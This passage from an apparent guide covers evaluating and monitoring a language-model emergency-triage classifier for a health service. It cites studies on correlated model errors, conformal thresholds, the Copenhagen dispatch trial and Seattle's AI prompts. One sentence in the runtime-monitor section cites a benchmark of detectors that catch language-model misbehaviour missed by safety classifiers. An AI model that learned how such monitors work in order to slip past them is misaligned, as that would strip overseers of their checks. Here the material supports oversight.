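Correlations could be quite different for emergency messages. The 0.07 correlation is also low partly because the errors of a model that is wrong 11% of the time can't correlate strongly with those of one that is wrong 34% of the time. Two detectors that each miss 10% would probably share more of their misses.

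Even models from different companies tend to make the same errors, as the three in the last row did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency among 349 models on a public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. A shared developer or base architecture raised this rate by about 7 or 8 percentage points. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, regardless of who had built them.

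A different model family is weak evidence of independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Hossain and colleagues found that models from one family shared more errors on one dataset but not on another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, recommends measuring the correlation between errors and repeating the measurement after every update. The health service can do this by counting the emergencies that both detectors miss. For the final test, it should treat the pair as one classifier and run the same 471 emergencies through it.

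A majority vote among more models can still miss a case, because the models that are right can be outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Letting any single model raise the alarm prevents outvoting, but it causes more false alarms and still misses the cases that every model gets wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems, about twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted.

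A second detector that uses different information is more likely to make different mistakes. The health service might use a home blood pressure reading or the number of times a patient has written that day, neither of which depends on the classifier's accuracy.

### Handing unsure cases to a person

Many designs call on a second check only when the first model is unsure. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a language model that judges whether lung nodules are cancerous. It settles 76.5% of cases itself and passes the rest to a specialist neural network. This saves work, but if the language model is confident and wrong, the case never reaches the specialist network.

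Confident errors are common. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 locally run models on 200 radiology questions and measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. Average confidence was 94.9 out of 100 for correct answers and 87.8 for wrong answers that could seriously harm a patient. These harmful errors made up 12% of all answers. About two thirds of them had a confidence of at least 80, so a service that handed over only answers below 80 for review would have missed them.

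Hand-over is still useful for truly borderline messages. The service then needs two thresholds. Messages below the lower one get automatic replies, those above the upper one go to dispatchers, and those in between go to nurses.

### Setting the hand-over rule with conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose such thresholds so that the error rate stays below a chosen level on average, even if the model's scores are badly calibrated. The steps below adapt the version that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) describe in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* for keeping errors low within each class:

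1. Collect n labelled emergencies that are in neither the training data nor the final test. Suppose there are 399.
2. Score them with the final version of the classifier and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the tolerable miss rate α, here 2.5%, and calculate k = α(n + 1), rounded down. Here k is 0.025 × 400 = 10.
4. Set the lower threshold at the k-th lowest score. Suppose the tenth-lowest is 0.008.
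5. Do the same from the other end with harmless messages. Suppose only 5% of them score above 0.20, which becomes the upper threshold.
6. For each new message, keep every label that is still plausible: "emergency" if the score is at least 0.008, and "harmless" if it is at most 0.20.

If only one label is left, the software acts on it. If both are left, a nurse reads the message. If the lower threshold is above the upper one, some messages will have no plausible label, and a nurse reads those too. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026) proposes the same rule for brain scans.

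The guarantee comes from counting. A new emergency of the same general kind is equally likely to take any of the 400 places in a ranking with the 399 old ones. In ten of those places it scores below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 10/400, or 2.5%. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to other kinds of error. For misses, their condition for an acceptable threshold is

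(misses among the n emergencies + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

To meet a 2.5% limit, the system can miss at most 9 of 399 emergencies. With fewer than 39 emergencies, even zero misses would not be enough to show that it meets the limit, so every message would have to go to a human.

#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 2.5% is an average over all sets of 399 emergencies that the service might have collected. For any one set, the true miss rate will usually be between 1.2% and 4.2%, and it will be above 2.5% about 46% of the time. To be 95% confident of staying below the limit, the service would have to set the threshold so that only 4 of the 399 fall below it. It should still run the separate test afterwards.

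A guarantee that holds on average also may not hold in every region. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a method that meets a 90% guarantee by always being right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10%. Calibrating each region separately fixes this where there are enough cases. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's forecasts, this kind of correction worked for most high-risk groups but not for the rarest, which had fewer than 20 calibration cases.

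Results can be poor for particular illnesses in the same way. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) tested the standard method, which calibrates on all cases together, on seven skin conditions. It met its overall target only because it exceeded the target on harmless moles while falling short on every other condition, including melanoma. The standard method would be useless for the health service, because emergencies are so rare that labelling every message harmless would meet the target. Calibrating on emergencies alone avoids that, but the classifier may still miss most carbon monoxide poisonings if the 399 include few of them.

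Mehrtens and colleagues also argue that conformal prediction shouldn't be used to decide which cases to automate, because it doesn't control how often single-label answers are right. With two labels, a method could return both labels in 90% of cases and a single wrong label in the other 10%, and still meet a 90% guarantee. This problem matters less here, because the service's limit is on the share of emergencies that get an automatic reply, which steps 1 to 4 control.

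The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases. If the service calibrates on emergencies, a change in the base rate alone does not break the guarantee, but a change in the kinds of emergency can. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested simple models for tabular data on eight supply-chain prediction tasks, before and after the COVID-19 pandemic took hold. The prediction sets were meant to contain the correct answer in 90% of cases. The share that did fell by 0.1 percentage points on one task and by 77.1 on another.

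Finally, when a classifier is poor, conformal prediction hands over more cases but doesn't improve the classifier. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the method came close to its 90% target but left 72.7% of cases undecided.

### Detectors of unfamiliar input and runtime monitors

A separate detector can flag messages unlike the training data. One common design turns each message into a list of numbers, measures how far it is from the nearest training messages and sends it to a nurse if the distance is too great. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026), such detectors caught misbehaviour by language models that safety classifiers missed, and the two together did better than a larger safety classifier alone.

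Runtime monitors also reject a lot of harmless input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) tested monitors for software that helps aircraft land by camera. Checking the operating conditions and looking for unfamiliar images cut the remaining hazard from 0.202 to 0.127, but it also reduced availability by 0.275, because the system can't use the model when a monitor rejects an image. Lee found that standard tests for changed data raised the alarm on all eight supply-chain tasks, including the one where performance barely changed. And a detector of unfamiliar input might well let "talking funny and dropping things" through, because the words are ordinary.

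A runtime monitor checks a model's inputs and outputs against written rules while the system runs. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built one for a simulated car. Their rule required the vision model to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of video frames. In 100 difficult runs, the model failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. In the other two, the model confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that. In 100 ordinary runs, the monitor raised no false alarms, which puts the true rate below about 3.6%.

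The 94% detection rate is weaker evidence than it looks because Yang and Wang defined a failure using much the same rule as the monitor checked. With only 31 failures, the monitor could also plausibly miss as many as one in five. The method works for video because a pedestrian doesn't vanish between frames, so an inconsistency is a sign of error, but a single text message has no next frame to compare. For the health service, monitors are better suited to checking the surrounding software, for example that every message has a score and that somebody opens every flag within five minutes.

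### Safety functions that work without the classifier

The health service can't copy the automatic shutdown in Flehmig and colleagues' hydrogen system, but it can add safeguards that work without reading the text. The form can have an emergency button that connects the patient directly to a dispatcher. Every automatic reply can include the ambulance number, and any second message from the same patient within a day can go to a nurse.

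These functions don't share the classifier's blind spots, but they take time and depend on the patient, and someone having a stroke may be unable to write again. If the classifier missed 100 patients' emergencies and 60 of those patients wrote again within an hour, nurses would find those 60 up to an hour late and miss the other 40. Before launch, the service can roughly estimate the real proportion from old records, which show how often people with emergencies wrote twice.

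### Noora Health's rule engine

Noora Health, a non-profit, answers more than 50,000 medical questions a month over WhatsApp, mostly from pregnant women and new parents in India. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Noora Health changed its emergency triage in June. Previously, a language model read each message together with a list of danger signs and classified it as an emergency or not. Now the model only extracts facts, and written rules determine whether the message is an emergency.

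The model first translates the message into English. It then identifies symptoms from a list of 184, using a vocabulary of 745 phrases that patients use, and extracts details such as the stage of pregnancy. A program then applies 231 rules written by clinicians. Under these rules, a seizure is always an emergency, reduced movement of the baby is an emergency only in the second or third trimester, and burning urination during pregnancy is an emergency only with a fever.

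The model is Gemini 2.5 Flash, a proprietary Google model that Noora Health has not fine-tuned. Jagga and colleagues had labelled data for fine-tuning but decided against it, because it would have put clinical policy into weights that the medical team "can neither read nor edit". They compared three designs on 427 real messages, 147 of them emergencies. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

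| Design | Emergencies missed, out of 147 | False alarms, out of 280 harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides, using a list of danger signs (old system) | 64 | 44 |
| Model decides, using the written rules | 24 | 87 |
| Model extracts symptoms, rule engine decides (new system) | 28 | 73 |

The new system misses fewer than half as many emergencies as the old one but raises about two thirds more false alarms. The improvement came from writing the rules down, since the model did about as well when it applied the rules itself. The benefit of the separate rule engine is that staff can trace each error. For example, the system missed a pregnant woman with a blood pressure of 167. The model had correctly extracted severe hypertension, but the rule covered only women enrolled as high-risk pregnancies, and she was enrolled under general health. Clinicians can fix this by widening the rule,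 without any retraining.

Clinicians have added 48 rules since the launch, and Jagga and colleagues say that they can do so without a costly new evaluation. That is reasonable for a rule that only adds alarms, although some of those alarms may be false. Narrowing a rule can create misses, so a narrowed rule needs a test. The test can take little work if the team stores the symptoms extracted from old messages and runs the new rules on them.

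A miss rate of 19% would be far too high for automatic replies, but it is tolerable at Noora Health because nurses answer the messages and make the final decision. The rules here replace the model's judgement rather than serving as a second detector, so an emergency whose symptom is missing from the vocabulary raises no alarm.

Nurses also provide the data on live performance. They see which messages the system has flagged and can mark a false alarm or a missed emergency while answering. By the time of the paper, the system had processed 152,421 messages and flagged 18.7% of them. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms and didn't report more missed emergencies than before.

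In the test, 38% of the flags were false alarms. Live messages seem easier, because the system flagged 26% of the harmless test messages but only 18.7% of all live ones. Nurses may also leave some false alarms unmarked, and Jagga and colleagues say nurses under time pressure make mistakes. The reports of missed emergencies are even weaker evidence, because nobody marks an emergency that both the system and the nurse miss. Noora Health is setting up checks on the nurses' corrections and plans a randomised trial of the whole WhatsApp service.

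Jagga and colleagues' objection to fine-tuning applies to a model that makes the decision. A fine-tuned open model could do the extraction and leave the decision to rules that clinicians can read. They didn't test this, so a service that tried it would have to measure how often the model misses a danger sign.

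## Trying it out with the people who will use it

A test on stored messages can't show what nurses and dispatchers will do with the classifier's output. They may ignore a correct flag, or trust the classifier so much that they stop looking for emergencies it hasn't flagged. The health service can find out safely by gradually increasing the classifier's influence while nurses keep reading every message.

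### Four stages

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | What must be true before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | The classifier scores live messages, but the staff don't see the scores | Crashes, delays, messages without a score, the real number of flags | The classifier scores every message in time, even in the busiest hours, and dispatchers could cope with the flags |
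| Advice to a few users | A few trained nurses see the flags | Whether they notice, understand and act on them | They open flags promptly, overrule wrong ones and still read the bottom of the queue |
| Controlled comparison | The service switches the flags on in some weeks and off in others, at random | Whether patients get help sooner, and whether anyone waits longer | Emergencies get help sooner overall, and nurses still find the ones that the classifier misses |
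| Wider use | More regions get the flags, and staff review less | Rare failures and slow changes in habits | Each new region has passed its own test |

A silent trial mainly tests everything around the model. If the server is down a quarter of the time, a classifier that misses 1% of the emergencies it reads will leave 26% of all emergencies unflagged. Live messages may also differ from the stored ones. For example, if nurses fill in the patient's age after reading a message, the archived messages will include an age but new ones won't.

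The next day, someone who isn't working the queue should compare the classifier's flags with the nurses' decisions. If a flagged message that a nurse closed turns out to describe a stroke, the service has to phone the patient. The trial is then no longer strictly silent, but otherwise a sick person would go without help for the sake of a cleaner experiment.

The second stage is too small to measure a benefit. If six nurses handle 5% of the messages, they will see only about 50 emergencies a month. Nurses who volunteer are also probably keener on the software than their colleagues. Watching them work is more useful at this point than measuring results. A supervisor can find out in an afternoon whether a nurse wrongly thinks the classifier has "cleared" the messages it didn't flag.

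The controlled comparison needs some care because patients share a queue. If a computer picks half of the messages at random and shows flags only for those, the flagged messages go ahead of the other half. The other half then wait longer than they would without the classifier, which makes its benefit look larger than it is. Switching the flags on and off by the week avoids most of this problem, but it takes many weeks, because a flu outbreak in one week could distort a comparison of only two.

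### The Copenhagen trial

The best-known controlled comparison in emergency dispatch took place in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a purpose-built model, so their results are indirect evidence about fine-tuned open models. For each second of an emergency call, the model used the audio to recalculate the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest, meaning the heart had stopped pumping blood. Dispatchers who recognise an arrest can send a doctor with the ambulance and tell the caller how to give CPR until help arrives.

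When the probability passed a threshold, a computer randomly displayed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or suppressed it. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they were instructed to send an ambulance and a doctor at once. The system also recorded the suppressed alerts, so half of the experiment was in effect a silent trial.

Of 5,242 randomised alerts, 4,283 were false. The researchers excluded these, along with repeat calls, calls in which someone had already started CPR and a few other groups. That left 654 confirmed arrests:

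| | Alert shown | Alert suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Dispatcher started CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 minutes | 2.48 minutes |

None of these differences was statistically significant.

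The model itself was good at recognising cardiac arrests. On the 169,049 calls it processed, 1,110 of which were arrests, its sensitivity was 85.0%, compared with 77.5% for the dispatchers. Its specificity was lower, at 97.4% compared with 99.6%, and because arrests are rare, only 17.8% of its alarms were for actual arrests. When dispatchers suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time.

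The emergency service received 226,130 calls in 16 months, and the model failed to process a quarter of them because its servers were too small for the load. Blomberg and colleagues report that the downtime affected cardiac arrest calls and other calls equally. The model's sensitivity over all calls was therefore about 64%, well below that of the dispatchers it was supposed to help.

### Why the accuracy held up and the benefit did not

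In an earlier test on recorded calls, the same model had a sensitivity of 84.1% and a specificity of 97.3%, almost exactly the same as on live calls. Blomberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is robust. But the recordings and the live calls both came from the Copenhagen service, so the result is little evidence of how the model would perform in another language or on a phone line with different sound quality.

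Blomberg and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit mainly to dispatchers not following the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have trained the dispatchers more. The alerts also had little room to help, because dispatchers who didn't see them still recognised 90.5% of the flagged arrests. Arrests that are easy for the model to detect are often easy for dispatchers to recognise too. Following every alert could have added at most 9.5 percentage points, but the researchers had sized the trial to detect a difference of 10.

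The trial was too small to show whether the alerts improved recognition. Its results are consistent with anything from about 2 points worse to 7 points better. If the true gain was the observed 2.6 points, a trial would need roughly 1,740 arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, five times as many as this one had.

The timing is stronger evidence that dispatchers didn't act on the alerts. On average, they recognised an arrest 20 seconds after an alert appeared, and 22 seconds after a suppressed alert would have appeared. Most of them probably kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves.

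That is understandable when 82% of the alerts are false, but it may have been the wrong policy. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is 28 more ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, so by the rule used earlier, obeying every alert is worthwhile if a missed arrest is more than 28 times as harmful as a needless emergency run. Many people would accept that trade, but a dispatcher who has just seen four false alerts in a row may not, and training would have to explain why it can still be right to follow an alarm that is usually wrong.

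### Hospital triage where the advice changed decisions

Andrew Taylor and colleagues had a better result with a triage system in three American emergency departments. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later economic analysis of the same data by Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, describes the system. The system, which is not a language model, uses each patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and known medical problems to predict the risk of critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. It turns these risks into a recommended triage level from 1 to 5. The triage nurse sees the recommendation and the reasons for it within seconds, and can choose another level.

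The researchers compared the 180 days before each department introduced the system with 180 days afterwards:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 4 and 5, the least urgent | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 1 and 2, the most urgent | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

Nurses sent many more patients to the fast track for mild cases, and the departments treated 9.6% more patients without extra staff or space. After adjusting for other changes, the researchers attribute about 16 of the 19 minutes to the system.

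This is good evidence that advice can change what triage nurses do, but weaker evidence that it makes patients safer. Shorter stays don't show that nurses missed fewer emergencies, which depends on how many of the 12,366 additional patients at levels 4 and 5 later needed critical care. In a before-and-after study, improvements that would have happened anyway can also be mistaken for effects of the software, especially between 2021 and 2023, when hospitals were recovering from the pandemic. The departments started using the software at different times, which makes a coincidence less likely. The economic analysis has eight authors, four of whom work for Danaher or Radiometer, both diagnostics companies.

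These nurses may have responded when the Copenhagen dispatchers didn't for several reasons. The hospital system gave a recommendation for every patient, when the nurse had to choose a level anyway, whereas the Copenhagen alert interrupted a phone call and was usually wrong. The hospital software also showed the nurses reasons, which it calculated from how much each fact about the patient had changed the prediction. A reason written by the health service's language model wouldn't be equivalent, because it might cite symptoms that the patient never mentioned, as some written reasons did in Wang and colleagues' eye-care data.

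### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

Alarm fatigue is the tendency to respond less to alarms after many false ones. At the Copenhagen centre, the high share of false alerts seems a likelier explanation than the total number of alerts, which people usually blame. The centre displayed only about five alerts a day across all its dispatchers.

The health service would do worse on this measure. At the lower threshold, only 980 of its 15,830 monthly flags are emergencies, or 6%. A dispatcher who opens ten flags has a better than even chance of finding no emergency. One remedy is to reserve the loud alarm for high scores and move the other flagged messages up the queue. The dispatchers then learn that the loud alarm is usually worth their attention. The service still has to check that somebody opens the quieter flags in time.

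Over-reliance is the opposite problem, in which people accept a machine's advice without checking it. With a classifier like this, the dangerous form is treating the absence of a flag as a sign that a message is harmless. Suppose that nurses working alone recognise 90% of emergencies, and that flags make them more alert to flagged messages but less careful with the rest:

| | Nurses alone recognise | Nurses who see flags recognise |
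|---|---|---|
| 900 emergencies that the classifier flags | 810 | 855 |
| 100 emergencies that it misses | 90 | 50 |
| **Total** | 900 | 905 |

The total has gone up slightly, but 40 patients whom the nurses would have found without the classifier now get no help.

The Copenhagen trial couldn't have detected this, because it included only calls on which the model had raised an alert and so left out every arrest the model missed. Its design still offered some protection, because dispatchers who saw no alert couldn't tell whether the model had detected nothing worrying, was suppressing an alert or was down. The health service could copy this by never displaying a "not an emergency" label or a low score.

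To measure over-reliance, the service can compare the share of the classifier's missed emergencies that nurses recognised in weeks with flags and in weeks without them. Reliably detecting a drop from 90% to 60% would take about 29 missed emergencies in each group. If the classifier misses 1% of emergencies, or ten a month, the comparison would last about six months. Training sessions with invented messages are quicker, but nurses who know they are being tested will read more carefully than on a busy night.

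A human check doesn't always add accuracy, even when the human works independently. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study in seven hospitals that compared how well a model and more than 500 triage nurses predicted which patients would be admitted, across nearly 50,000 visits. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's produced no significant gain. Predicting admission is different from judging whether someone needs help right now, and nurses may recognize a dying patient from signs that hardly affect average accuracy over 50,000 visits. But a service that relies on its nurses to catch the classifier's misses should measure how many they catch.

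### Live prompts in Seattle

The Seattle Fire Department uses proprietary software from Corti, a Danish company. In *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026), a Seattle Times investigation, the department says it first used Corti's AI only on completed calls, to check that dispatchers had asked the right questions. Since December 2023 the software has listened to all 911 medical calls live, and it prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs the line. Its nurses can give advice, arrange a video consultation, send a car to take the patient to a clinic or order an ambulance.

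A dispatcher who follows a wrong prompt in Seattle may deny a quick ambulance to someone who needs one, whereas following a false alert in Copenhagen meant sending an ambulance that nobody needed.

The department says its dispatchers make every decision. Assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that they have the final authority and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. Corti likewise says that it supports their clinical judgement rather than replacing it. Fire chief Harold Scoggins told the city council in September that the nurse line exists because calls are rising rapidly and the department has a limited number of units to send, according to KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026).

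Critics object that the department ran the prompts for more than two years without telling callers or holding a public review. The department also had no measures of patient outcomes to share when the Seattle Times asked. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, said it was unclear whether the system was good or bad for callers, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

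The few published figures only measure activity. A 2024 Corti news release credited the prompts with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line, but the department has since corrected that figure to 32%. If the prompts caused all of that increase, about one in four callers sent to the nurse line would not have been sent there without them. That would make it hard to argue that the software makes little difference because a human decides. The extra transfers may all have been correct, but counting them can't establish that.

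The prompts also failed to make dispatchers more consistent in using the nurse line, which was one of their purposes. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, reported this at a symposium in 2025. He still considered the system validated and said the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. Under the stages described above, a service would first need to know how many emergencies the existing prompts had diverted.

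In 2019, before any of this, a technology officer in the city government warned the department that AI on medical calls could treat people unequally, and recommended countermeasures, including a plan to inform the public. Those recommendations were apparently barely acted on, according to *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a later Seattle Times story carried by The Daily Chronicle. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) lists accents, disabilities and race among the sources of bias named in the memo. The worry about accents has a technical basis, because speech software works better for some speakers than for others, as the linguist Emily Bender and her co-author explain in their newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. For a system that listens to calls, each accent is a region in the sense used earlier and needs its own test.

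Some accounts also link the AI to a death that it could not have influenced. In 2022, 71-year-old Pamela Hogan waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after a transfer to the nurse line, and was later found dead. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled this summer. The live prompts began in December 2023, the year after she died. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, nonetheless describes the use of Corti's AI as contributing to at least one wrongful-death lawsuit.

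Her case does bear on what an evaluation would have to measure. When the department opened the nurse line in 2022, it stopped applying the city's time limits to ambulances the nurses ordered, and stopped tracking how long callers waited for them. *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* (Beekman, 2026) reports that Scoggins told the council such calls "are now out of our system". Without AMR's records, the city can't find out how many of the callers it transferred had an emergency, or how long they waited.

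Bob Kettle, who chairs the council's public safety committee, wants the city to track these waits and consider time limits. AMR signed a new five-year contract last year and would have to agree. The University of Washington is evaluating the AI program, but the department gave the council no details. In November, experts called on the department to suspend the prompts until after a public evaluation. The mayor's office has promised an update on all the city's AI in early 2027, according to NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI*, a summary made partly with AI tools.

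### Loosening oversight step by step

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, began with less urgent calls. Kim reports in *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI* that an AI agent called Ava has answered the county's non-emergency line since late 2024 and has processed more than 200,000 calls. This year the county added a second system, Cora, which follows live 911 calls and shows dispatchers which details they have collected, while a human still does all the talking. Starting with the non-emergency line limits the harm from most mistakes, but some people phone it with a real emergency, and we can't tell from the county's figure how many of those Ava recognised. Ava also went live on the day of a historic storm. Calls on such a day are probably as unusual as they ever get, so it would be better used for a silent trial.

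A service can also loosen its oversight after a fixed number of cases. In an invented example with much lower stakes, an AI prescribes acne treatments and can choose only from a short list of skin creams. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a doctor reviews the prescriptions after the AI has issued them. After that, a doctor reviews only a weekly sample.

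If no serious error occurs in 100 patients, the rule of three puts the error rate below about 3%. With 500 patients, the limit falls to 0.6%. Those sample sizes may be enough for a skin cream that a patient can stop using, but they are far too small for the health service, where 500 messages contain about five emergencies. Even if the classifier caught all five, its miss rate could still be as high as 45%. The service should therefore define its stages by the number of emergencies and set a maximum number of misses for each, since without that limit a bad classifier could advance too.

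Reviewing decisions afterwards also works less well in an emergency. A doctor can change an acne prescription the next day, but a nurse who reads a message about a stroke the next day is too late. When the service first switches on automatic replies in a region, a nurse should approve each one before it goes out. If the service then moves to reviewing replies after they are sent, nurses still have to read the messages within minutes, so the change saves them little time.

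Each stage also needs a written rule for going back, such as putting nurses back in charge of every message after a set number of misses in a month. The rule works only if the service still employs enough nurses to follow it.

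## Monitoring after release and retesting after changes

Nobody notices when the classifier misses an emergency, whereas dispatchers discover a false alarm when they open the message. With the developer's model, 96,130 messages a month go unflagged, and 100 of them are emergencies. If a clinician rereads 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged messages each month, she will find one emergency a month on average, and none in about a third of months. A better classifier is even harder to check this way. If it leaves 80,000 messages a month unflagged and only 10 are emergencies, the same audit will find one every eight months on average.

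### Finding the misses

The service can reread a larger share of the messages that scored just below the threshold, then reweight the results as it did for its enriched test set. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested a version of this on six datasets. Their method divides the cases into groups and picks more of the doubtful ones within each group. On handwritten digits, which the model misread 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as 900 random ones. On breast cancer data, the method was only 1.65 times as efficient as random sampling, and choosing by score alone, without groups, did slightly worse than random.

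This works less well for emergencies that the classifier confidently scores as harmless. Suppose the service rereads 1,000 of the 5,000 messages closest to the threshold and finds 12 emergencies, which suggests about 60 among all 5,000. It also rereads 1,000 of the other 91,130 messages and finds none. By the rule of three, the second group could still contain up to about 270 emergencies.

*Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used the commercial model Jev to find mentions of pregnancy in police crash reports, has the same weakness. Reviewers checked 28 reports that the model had called negative and found one miss, which represented 4.9 reports after weighting. The other 27 each represented about 55 reports on average, so one more miss among them could have made the estimated number of missed reports twelve times as high.

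Hospital, ambulance and death records are a better place to look. If 1,000 of the unflagged patients reached a hospital within three days, including 80 of the 100 missed emergencies, a clinician rereading their messages would find one miss in every 12 or 13. The drawback is that hospital records may take weeks to arrive. By contrast, the National Academies note that software predicting the paths of cars and pedestrians can be recalibrated while it runs, because the true paths are known within seconds.

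Reports from patients and staff come sooner, and each one deserves an investigation. But their number depends on how easy reporting is, and, as with the nurses' corrections at Noora Health, they don't include emergencies that everyone overlooked. The service can also send invented messages with known answers through the live system every few minutes and check that the flag reaches a dispatcher's screen, marked as a test. This would quickly reveal an overloaded server like the one in Copenhagen, but because the test messages stay the same, it can't show that patients have started writing about something new.

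#### Who does the rereading

People who look for something rare tend to overlook it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) reports an experiment on a medical crowdsourcing platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed blasts, a type of immature blood cell. Labellers missed fewer blasts when the practice images, on which they received feedback, were balanced between those with and without blasts. The health service could add known emergencies to each audit batch and tell auditors afterwards which ones they missed. This would also measure how many emergencies the auditors miss.

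A second language model could reread all 96,130 messages, but rare labelling errors would distort its count of emergencies, just as they distort a test set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when one item in 1,000 is a true positive, a model that wrongly marks 0.1% of the harmless items makes about as many false finds as real ones. Such a model is useful for finding missed emergencies, because clinicians could easily read the 200 or so messages it flags. But it can't establish how many remain, since language models tend to miss the same cases.

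*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a way to correct for a model's labelling errors. The model labels everything, people label a small sample, and the difference between their labels and the model's on that sample is used to correct the overall figure. In the paper's case studies, this method detected problems more accurately and sooner than either kind of label alone. For the service, the human sample would still need to contain some missed emergencies, so it should come from the linked records as well as from random messages.

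### How quickly a decline becomes visible

To detect a rise in the miss rate from p₀ to p₁ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the service needs about this many confirmed emergencies:

n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 20% requires n = 69 emergencies. The islands have 50 emergencies a month, so this takes about six weeks, and by then the classifier will have missed about 14 people there. The count has to include the emergencies the classifier missed, so the delay in the hospital records adds to the six weeks.

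The formula underestimates the number of cases needed when misses are very rare. For detecting a rise in the miss rate from 1% to the regional limit of 5%, it gives 76 cases, but an exact calculation gives 110, with an alarm at the fourth miss. The islands would need more than two months to collect 110 cases.

A control chart is a simple way to watch for such a rise. The service plots each region's confirmed misses every month and investigates when they reach a limit that chance would rarely produce. Five regions give 60 monthly results a year, so a 5% risk of a false alarm each time would mean about three false alarms a year. The limits below keep the risk under 1% each time for a classifier that normally misses 1% of emergencies:

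| Region | Emergencies a month | Misses expected | Investigate at | Chance of noticing a 5% miss rate within a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 500 | 5 | 12 | over 99% |
| Suburbs | 250 | 2.5 | 8 | 94% |
| Farmland | 120 | 1.2 | 5 | 72% |
| Mountains | 80 | 0.8 | 4 | 57% |
| Islands | 50 | 0.5 | 4 | 24% |

These figures assume that the service finds every miss. If it finds only half, the chances are much lower.

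Small regions also need a chart that remembers earlier months. One such chart keeps a running total S:

new S = max(0, old S + misses − 0.025 × emergencies)

The 0.025 is the miss rate at which the evidence supports 1% and 5% equally. Two misses a month on the islands would never reach the monthly limit of four, but S would rise by 0.75 each month and reach 3 after four months. The service can simulate ordinary months to choose a limit for S that rarely causes false alarms.

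*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal tests of this kind, including separate tests for subgroups. Its framework assumes that cases within each period are independent, but a flu outbreak or a bus crash would violate that assumption. A clinician should therefore read the missed messages before anyone decides what a high count means.

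### Drift monitors and accuracy estimates without labels

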